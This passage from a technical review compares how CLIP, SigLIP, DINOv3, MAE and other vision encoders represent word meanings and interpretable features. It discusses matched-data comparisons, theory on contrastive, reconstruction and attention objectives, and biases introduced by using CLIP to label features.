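The vocabulary had 1,481 real words and names and 80 invented ones. In one test, a country counts as correct if its capital is among its ten nearest neighbours in the whole vocabulary. In another, the score is the share of a noun's ten nearest nouns that are in its category, such as animals or food. The last column of the table tests the link to pictures of things. A class name such as "tiger" counts as correct if the average embedding of tiger photographs is among the ten nearest to the name's direction, out of 1,000 ImageNet classes. All values are percentages.

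| Encoder | Nouns in the same category | Capital found | Synonym found | Photographs of the named class found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Base | 29.7 | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.5 |
| SigLIP 2, Base | 31.8 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 63.0 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 30.8 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |
| DINOv3, Huge | 26.9 | 60.0 | 6.0 | 64.5 |
| DINOv3, Large | 22.3 | 11.7 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| DINOv3, Base | 19.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
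| DINOv2, largest | 18.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| MAE, Huge | 18.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Untrained transformer | 18.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Chance | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The two largest DINOv3 models find as many capitals as CLIP does. Shared letters are unlikely to explain this, because the team balanced the noun categories across groups of similarly spelled words, and countries share hardly more letters with their capitals than random words of the same length do. The untrained transformer provides a measure of how much structure comes from the shapes of the words alone. Labels in the photographs don't explain the link to photographs either, because the link was about as strong when the team used only photographs without detected text.

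DINOv3, an encoder trained only on images, can place a written word near the thing it names in its embedding space. This weakens the inference that captions are the reason CLIP's spider neurons respond to both the animal and its written name. However, Gjølbye and colleagues measured whole embeddings, so they haven't shown that DINOv3 has a neuron or an SAE feature that responds to both a thing and its written name.

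SigLIP 2 scored low for capitals, possibly because the test used the average of its patch tokens instead of its attention pooling, which may select information about words that the plain average dilutes. The low score is therefore not clear evidence that captions aren't enough to produce this structure.

Model size complicates the comparison in the other direction. CLIP's model is Base-sized, and the DINOv3 model of the same size found no capitals, even though it was trained partly to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model, which found 60% of them. Captions may therefore let a small encoder learn word meanings that an image-only encoder learns only when it is large, if at all.

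CLIP and DINOv3 also differ in which word meanings they capture. In a test with equal numbers of concrete and abstract words, CLIP matched 15 concrete and 17 abstract words to their synonyms, while the largest DINOv3 matched 17 and 5. This would be expected if DINOv3 learned word meanings mainly from the things around the words in pictures, but the counts are small. In every vision encoder, spelling still affected similarity more than meaning did. A word like "torch" was usually closer to a similarly spelled word, "touch", than to its synonym, "flashlight". In CLIP, the synonym was closer in only 13 of 150 such cases.

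The cause of the structure in DINOv3 isn't known. The model trains without captions, but its training pictures contain a lot of text, because they come mainly from public Instagram posts, where words appear next to the things they name and next to other words. Web-DINO with 1 billion parameters, trained on MetaCLIP's pictures, was no better than the untrained transformer at finding capitals, so neither a large web collection nor a billion parameters is enough. The team didn't test the larger Web-DINO models, which caught up with CLIP in question answering. The 7-billion-parameter version would be a useful test because it is the same size as the largest DINOv3 and has a counterpart trained on the same pictures with their captions.

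Gjølbye and colleagues also briefly trained ten image-only encoders on COCO captions, using pictures with no detected text. This raised the Huge DINOv3 model's scores on synonyms and noun categories but lowered its score on capitals. The other nine encoders changed very little. Brief caption training seems to bring out word meanings that an encoder already has more readily than it creates new ones.

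### Counting active features

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, report about 5 active visual features per image for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA and 9 for DINOv2. This count appears to be a simple measure of how much the encoders represent, and the researchers infer from it that the two image-only encoders activate more concepts.

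These numbers count distinct visual tokens, not SAE features in the encoders. The team passed each encoder's patch tokens through a trained linear layer into the language model Gemma-2-2B and analysed them there with SAEs trained on text. For each image, they found the most strongly activating visual token in each layer of the language model and counted the distinct tokens. If the same token ranked first in all 26 layers, the count would be 1, however many features were active on it.

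The count may reflect where information sits more than how much there is. A related test measured how often the token that most activates a concept such as "cat" lies on the cat. The rate was 20.1% for CLIP, 70.2% for I-JEPA and 92.7% for DINOv2. CLIP did better with larger language models but stayed well behind. The three encoders were trained on different pictures, so this difference can't be attributed to the captions either.

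SAEs trained on the encoders themselves give far higher counts, as Joseph and colleagues found for CLIP, and the counts depend heavily on the settings, even within one encoder. For DINOv2's Base model, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports 552 per token at layer 6 with a dictionary of 6,144 features, but 76 at layer 11 with a dictionary of 3,072.

Using the same recipe for both encoders doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of how many features they use. Ding and colleagues trained transcoders, sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer, on CLIP and a DINO model with the same dictionary size. They fixed the number of active features at 1,024 per token, so the encoders can't differ in that number. About 5% of CLIP's 589,824 features, or roughly 29,500, are active somewhere in a given image. The DINO figure would depend partly on that model's smaller patches,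 which give it more tokens. A fair count would need the same number of tokens and the same reconstruction error, while letting the number of active features per token vary.

### Which differences survive?

The best evidence for an effect of captions is CLIP's advantage in recognising car models, which hardly changes when the models being compared are trained on the same pictures. Fan and colleagues didn't include a test of this kind, so we don't know whether the advantage shrinks with scale. CLIP also tends to group pictures by object and written word, while DINO groups them by colour and style. This difference also appears when the training pictures are the same, but the evidence for it is weaker.

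CLIP's advantage in reading text also remains when the training data is matched, both at 10 million pictures and at 2 billion. It shrinks as image-only encoders get larger and process more pictures, and selecting training pictures that contain more text can reverse it on charts. CLIP's overall advantage in question answering is even less certain, because it was close to zero in one of the two small comparisons, and the image-only encoder did better at the largest sizes.

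No one has searched for the "Brazil" and "accident" features in encoders trained on matched pictures. DINOv3 links the written names of countries and their capitals, which weakens the case that such associations require captions, but a link between two written words is different from a feature that responds to a flag, a city and a pavement. Repeating the search on Liu and colleagues' two encoders would take fairly little work, but their 10 million training pictures may include too few from Brazil for either encoder to learn the "Brazil" feature.

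Fan and colleagues also trained MAE on the MetaCLIP images, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison for masked image modelling. At every size from 1 to 5 billion parameters, MAE did better than Web-DINO on questions about charts and written text and worse on the other kinds of question. Two image-only objectives can therefore lead to different strengths on the same images, and MAE's old reputation for weak features is partly due to ImageNet, where few images contain text.

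CLIP, DINO and MAE exist in versions trained on the same 2 billion images, but the published comparison uses question answering to evaluate them and includes no SigLIP model trained on those images. No study appears to have trained CLIP, SigLIP and MAE on the same data and then compared their neurons or SAE features.

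## Why does the objective affect which features people can interpret?

Without a comparison of features on matched data, explanations of the objective's role rest on theory and indirect evidence. Training on captions may filter out visual information that words don't convey. Training to predict pixels may lead an encoder to devote its capacity to light and colour instead of objects. Contrastive and masked losses may lead attention heads to attend to different parts of the image. Part of the difference may come from the measurements, because researchers often use CLIP to name and score the features of other encoders. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each leads to a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

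### Captions as a filter

CLIP can match a photograph to its caption only by using information they share. The caption expresses that information in words, so CLIP's embedding should consist of properties that people can name.

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove part of this argument under strict assumptions. They describe a matched pair as

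picture = f₁(c, s, m₁)

caption = f₂(c, s̃, m₂)

Here c is the content, which is identical in the picture and the caption. The style s can differ between them, so the caption depends on a changed version, s̃. m₁ affects only the picture, and m₂ affects only the caption. For a photograph of a cow, c might be the animal and its place in the frame, s its colour, m₁ the lighting and m₂ the caption's wording.

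Let g₁ and g₂ be the two encoders. With a very large number of mismatched pairs, and with squared distance in place of cosine similarity, the softmax loss behaves roughly like

L = E‖g₁(picture) − g₂(caption)‖ − ½ [H(g₁(picture)) + H(g₂(caption))]

where E is the average over matched pairs and H is the entropy, which is higher when the outputs are more spread out. The theorem states that encoders which minimise this loss satisfy

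g₁(picture) = h₁(c) and g₂(caption) = h₂(c)

for some invertible functions h₁ and h₂. The outputs therefore contain all of the content and nothing else.

The distance term removes everything the picture and caption don't share. If the picture's output depended on the lighting, the caption's output could not match it, because the caption contains no information about the lighting. The same holds for style, since every style property sometimes differs between picture and caption. The entropy term keeps the shared content, because the outputs can fill the available space only if they use all of that content.

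The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The picture and the caption each determine their own hidden properties completely.
- All the properties vary continuously.
- The content never differs between a picture and its caption.
- The output has exactly as many dimensions as there are content properties.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

CLIP violates most of the proof's assumptions. Whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat is not a continuous property. Captions of similar photographs mention different things, so hardly any property is always shared between a picture and its caption. Matched image and caption embeddings also stay far apart after training (the modality gap). The proof doesn't cover SigLIP's sigmoid loss, but the argument about unshared properties should still apply, because SigLIP also compares pictures only with captions.

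Daunhawer and colleagues tested a less ideal case with computer-drawn scenes and generated captions. Each caption correctly gave the object's shape and position, named its colour from a varying list of colour words, and left out its rotation, the background colour and the position of the spotlight. After contrastive training, they tried to predict each property from the picture's embedding. Shape and position were easy to predict unless the embedding had fewer than three or four dimensions. Colour was also predictable when the embedding had enough dimensions. The embedding mostly lost the properties that the captions left out, however many dimensions it had. This supports the idea that contrastive training filters out what captions omit, at least for simple scenes whose captions follow fixed rules.

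The theorem allows h₁ to mix the content in any reversible way, so it doesn't guarantee that single features will be nameable. Suppose the content consists of two numbers, d for how much a picture looks like a dog and o for how much it looks like an outdoor scene. An encoder that outputs d and o satisfies the theorem, and so does one that outputs d + o and d − o. In the second encoder, one unit responds both to dogs and to outdoor scenes. The filter can explain which information CLIP keeps, but separating that information into nameable features requires something else, such as the sparsity that Qin and colleagues built into CLIP's embedding or an SAE trained afterwards.

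The filter also applies only to the output. Earlier layers still have to detect edges and textures to recognise the things that captions mention, so CLIP and image-only encoders should differ mainly in their late layers. The hand-labelled features of CLIP and DINOv2 are consistent with this, but the labelling categories were too broad to test it.

Image-only contrastive training also filters features, since it keeps what two altered views of a photograph share. A fair test of the caption filter would therefore compare CLIP with MoCo, an image-only contrastive model, on the same pictures. If short texts described MoCo's late features as often as CLIP's, captions would not be the main reason people can interpret CLIP's features. CLIP recognises car models better than DINO even on matched pictures, which is evidence for the caption filter. Some DINOv3 models are evidence against it, because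 they learned without captions to place a written name near the thing it names.

### Pixel variance and objects

MAE's loss measures errors in colour values, so the largest gains come from whatever changes those values most. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that this is seldom what identifies an object. They start from a linear encoder V that serves both a classifier W and a decoder Z:

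L = ‖W V x − y‖² + λ ‖Z V x − x‖²

Here x is the picture, y is its label, and λ sets the weight of reconstruction. With λ near zero, the best encoder keeps the information that predicts the label. With a very large λ, it performs principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the pixels vary most. The same encoder is best for both goals only if those directions also predict the label.

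Suppose pictures vary in overall brightness with a variance of 100 and in one fine detail with a variance of 1, and only the detail distinguishes cats from dogs. An encoder with a single output has an average squared reconstruction error of 1 if it stores the brightness and 100 if it stores the detail. Training for reconstruction therefore leads it to store the brightness, and a classifier using that output can do no better than chance. With two outputs the encoder can store both, but it learns the detail much later. In the simplest linear model, gradient descent learns each direction at a rate proportional to its variance, so when the model has learned 99% of the brightness, it has learned less than 5% of the detail.

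To test the argument on real photographs, Balestriero and LeCun removed some of these directions from TinyImagenet, a set of small pictures, and trained a ResNet on what was left. The network reached 45% accuracy with the directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with low-variance directions that explain only 20%. This shows that pixel variance is a poor guide to what a classifier needs. The experiment doesn't separate two distinct kinds of information, though, because the two sets of directions overlap, as their shares add up to more than 100%.

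The mismatch was small for pictures without backgrounds and grew with more realistic scenes and more classes. This may help explain why MAE did well on charts and written text in Fan and colleagues' comparison. On a printed page, the letters and lines account for much of the pixel variance, so a model has to represent them to reconstruct the page.

Slow learning is a more plausible problem for MAE than a shortage of capacity. MAE's accuracy was still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, and capacity is probably not the main limit, since a patch token in the Base model has as many numbers as the patch has colour values. Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. For the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. An encoder can therefore represent objects well without reconstructing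 pictures any worse, but the reconstruction loss does little to encourage this.

Hiding patches changes the argument, since a model can't fill in a missing patch by copying its colours. In the linear analysis, masking made reconstruction more useful for classification on datasets where the two tasks had been poorly aligned, such as CIFAR-100. It usually made reconstruction less useful on a dataset of handwritten digits, where the tasks were already well aligned. Adding random noise to the pixels provably makes no difference in this analysis. So the results for plain reconstruction probably overstate the problem for MAE.

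They also don't fit every observation of masked models. The directions in which photographs vary most are mostly broad patterns of light and colour, yet Park and colleagues found that SimMIM relied more on texture than MoCo did. Masking may explain this too, but it doesn't follow from the variance argument alone.

More direct evidence comes from Masked Siamese Networks, which hide patches but match the embeddings of two views instead of rebuilding pixels. Shekhar and colleagues found that such a network resembled MoCo and DINO more than it resembled reconstruction models. The difference between the two groups therefore seems to come from what the network predicts rather than from masking.

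But all this evidence concerns classification and the similarity of whole representations, not whether people can understand a feature. A high-variance direction can be easy to describe, such as "bright at the top and dark at the bottom". The argument can explain why MAE might have fewer object features than CLIP, but not why MAE's features should be harder to name. Even the claim about object features would fail if two encoders trained on the same masked pictures, one to predict pixels and the other to predict vectors, had equally many object features.

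### Where attention goes

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) study how training produces the attention maps that Park and colleagues and others had measured. They use images made of several areas. All patches within an area have the same content, and one "global" area is much larger than the other "local" ones.

Suppose a dog covers 60% of the patches in a picture, a ball 20% and a bowl 20%. Three perpendicular vectors of length 1 represent their contents, and each token's output is the average of the contents it attends to, weighted by attention. When a token has to reconstruct a hidden patch of the ball, its squared error is 0 if it attends only to the visible patches of the ball, 1.04 if it spreads its attention evenly over the picture, and 2 if it attends only to the dog. Minimising reconstruction error therefore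 encourages every token to attend to its own area.

The contrastive model averages all token outputs into one vector and compares it with the vector for another altered view of the same picture. If every token attends to its own area, the average is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for both views, and their dot product is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. If every token attends to the dog, the average is (1, 0, 0) and the dot product is 1. Attending only to the ball would also give 1, but attention starts evenly spread, so the dog begins with the largest share and training increases that share fastest.

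Huang and colleagues prove that, in their model, gradient descent produces different attention patterns under the two objectives. After training with masked reconstruction, each hidden patch gives nearly all its attention to visible patches in its own area, even when that area is small. If the imbalance is large, a token in a small area first loses attention to the global area, and then its attention to its own area grows. After contrastive training, all tokens attend to the global area, even when the imbalance is mild.

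The proof concerns a much simpler network than MAE or MoCo:

- It has one layer with one attention head, no MLP and a fixed value matrix.
- The altered views differ only in which patches are hidden, unlike MoCo's.
- No two types of picture share any content.
- There are no captions.

The model assumes that images share no content, so it can't explain why MoCo's attention picks out the main object even when the background is larger. In a photograph of a small bird, for example, the sky fills the largest area, but attending to it would do little to distinguish the photograph from others because many photographs show sky.

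Captions could also change the result. In the toy picture, training on the caption "a dog with a ball and a bowl" encourages the encoder to represent all three. CLIP's late heads attend over long distances, as MoCo's do, but the theorem does not show that captions cause this.

Huang and colleagues measured how much a token's position affects where it attends in real encoders. For every patch, they listed the coordinates of the patches it attends to most, then averaged the distance between these lists. Unlike attention distance, this measure can distinguish tokens that all attend to the same places from tokens that each attend to a different faraway place. In the last layer, MAE's attention varied more between tokens than that of MoCo v3, DINO and DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. DeiT's result suggests that uniform attention comes from training with an objective for the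 whole image, even without a contrastive loss.

How widely tokens attend may affect whether people can interpret their features. If all tokens collect information from the same object, their features may describe that object, which usually has a name. Tokens that attend to small areas may build features for local patterns without names. This is plausible, but neither the theorem nor the attention measurements examine features. Park and colleagues' versions of MoCo with attention restricted to small windows would allow a direct test. If people could name features in these models as often as in ordinary MoCo, the reach of attention would not explain much about interpretability.

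### CLIP as the judge

Researchers often name or score another encoder's features by translating them into CLIP's space or by using CLIP to measure how similar the images that activate each feature are. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* points out that labels from CLIP depend on a fixed vocabulary and miss concepts that CLIP can't represent. An encoder could therefore look less interpretable just because it differs from CLIP.

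Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, offer a way to estimate how much such a translation loses. They split an encoder's final representation into the contributions cᵢ of its attention heads and MLPs, then learn a linear map fᵢ for each contribution by minimising

L = E[1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), CLIP embedding)] + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

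The first term brings the translated sum close to CLIP's embedding of the same image. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation, so a property that dominates a component before translation still dominates it afterwards.

Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the translation on DeiT, which has its own vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. TextSpan can use these vectors, without CLIP, to choose ten classes that describe a component. The researchers then translated the component and chose ten classes again using CLIP's text embeddings. On average, only 18.5% of the classes matched exactly. Two random lists of ten would agree on about 1%, so the translation keeps some of the meaning, but most labels change. The translated sum was still close to CLIP's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.83, so a good match for the whole representation doesn't guarantee good labels for its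 parts.

For one component, DeiT's own vectors gave a list of mostly household things, including a wardrobe, a medicine cabinet, a desk, a refrigerator and a bathtub. After translation, the list still had a bathtub and a dining table, but also a snorkel, a red wolf and a kind of mushroom. Someone who saw only the second list might call the component polysemantic, although the translation may have introduced the unrelated items. Exact matching is strict, since it counts "bookstore" and "library" as different. But a texture component in MAE, which Balasubramanian and colleagues didn't test, could fare worse, because ImageNet classes and CLIP's embedding may contain nothing close to it, and TextSpan would still return ten phrases.

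Balasubramanian and colleagues also replaced the direct contributions of CLIP's last few layers with averages, and accuracy on ImageNet fell quickly to zero. The same happened with DINOv2. In DINO, DeiT and two other models trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell gradually and reached zero only after they had ablated more than half the layers. They conclude that training on ImageNet leads a model to store useful features in several layers at once. If so, removing one component from DINO may do little even if the component's label is correct, which makes causal tests of labels harder to interpret. Captions are unlikely to explain the difference between CLIP and DINO, because DINOv2 trains without captions and behaves like CLIP here.

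Kravets and colleagues don't use CLIP's text encoder, because the text SAEs for their language model already have labelled features. They trained a linear layer to feed patch tokens into the language model, either in the ordinary way or with an added reward for tokens the text SAE can reconstruct. With DINOv2, the reward roughly tripled how often another language model confirmed that one of the strongest features named something in the picture. DINOv2 itself was unchanged, so a score of this kind depends heavily on how the linear layer maps patch tokens into the language model.

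The causal tests show the same dependence. Kravets and colleagues tried to remove an object from the language model's description, or replace it with something else, by changing the tokens that covered it. A language model scored each result from 0, for failure, to 2, for a change that left the rest of the description accurate. The table gives averages over 100 pictures.

| Encoder | Source of the directions | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
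|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Text SAE, ordinary training | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | Text SAE, added reward | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | Text SAE, ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| I-JEPA | Text SAE, added reward | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | Text SAE, ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CLIP | Text SAE, added reward | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | SAE trained on CLIP | 0.71 | 0.60 |

DINOv2 does worse than CLIP with one translation and much better with the other. CLIP scores higher with directions from an SAE trained on CLIP than with either translation. The test also favours encoders whose tokens describe their own patches, which CLIP's often don't. The test therefore can't show that DINOv2's own features are easier to interpret than CLIP's, but it does show that an encoder trained without captions can do well with a text-based translation that fits it. Learning that translation took more than a million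 captions and other training examples.

Scores based on image similarity have a related problem, because they depend on which model measures the similarity. When CLIP is used to score its own features, as in some of Pach and colleagues' tests, the score may partly reflect CLIP's consistency with itself.

Human studies can avoid both problems by showing people only pictures. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) concludes that greater scale is not enough to make vision models easier to interpret. This suggests that CLIP's much larger training set probably doesn't make its features more interpretable than MAE's, but it doesn't settle whether the objective does. The newer blind ratings by researchers and students also used no text model, but they compared SAE features with neurons rather than comparing training objectives.

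People could rate the clarity of CLIP's and MAE's features without knowing which encoder each feature comes from. If they rated the two sets equally clear while CLIP-based labels favoured CLIP, the use of those labels would explain most of the gap, but it couldn't if people also found CLIP's features much clearer.

### A texture in MAE and an accident in CLIP

An SAE trained on MAE might have a feature for a fine diagonal weave, active on patches of a basket, a sweater and a wire fence. This example is hypothetical because researchers have hardly studied SAE features in MAE. Stevens and colleagues did find an "accident" feature in CLIP, which responds to crashed cars and planes.

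The loosest standard is whether people can tell what a feature responds to. Whether a feature meets it would depend as much on how the images are shown as on the feature itself. With whole pictures, the accident feature would probably pass, but the weave feature might fail because a basket, a sweater and a fence seem to have nothing in common. With close-ups of the active patches, people would probably see the weave at once and could pick out new examples.

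A CLIP-based similarity score would probably have the same problem. CLIP gives even unrelated pictures a fairly high similarity, and pictures of a basket, a sweater and a fence might score only slightly higher. Pictures of crashes would probably score well because they share a subject that captions often mention.

A stricter standard requires a short description that fits weak activations as well as strong ones. "Fine diagonal weave" is short, but the feature might respond only to lines at a certain angle and spacing. CLIP might label it "basket", which would wrongly predict that the feature ignores sweaters. "Accident" is a familiar word and suits the pictures that activate CLIP's feature most, but that isn't enough to meet the standard, because weaker activations might include scrapyards, fire engines or anything bent out of shape. To find out, researchers would have to sample pictures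 at every level of activation and check how well the label predicts the activations.

The causal standard requires a change in the output that matches the description. Researchers could test the weave feature without words or a classifier by keeping MAE's decoder, removing the feature from the visible patches and looking at how the model fills in the hidden ones. If the description is right, the decoder should draw smoother cloth but reconstruct grass and sky as well as before.

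Researchers could test the accident feature by removing it from CLIP's patch tokens before the last layer and comparing the picture's new embedding with two phrases. The picture's similarity to "a photo of a car crash" should fall much more than its similarity to "a photo of a car". If both fell equally, the feature would contribute to recognising cars in general, and "accident" would describe the pictures that activate it but not its effect on the output. Stevens and colleagues' causal tests used other features, so the prediction remains open.
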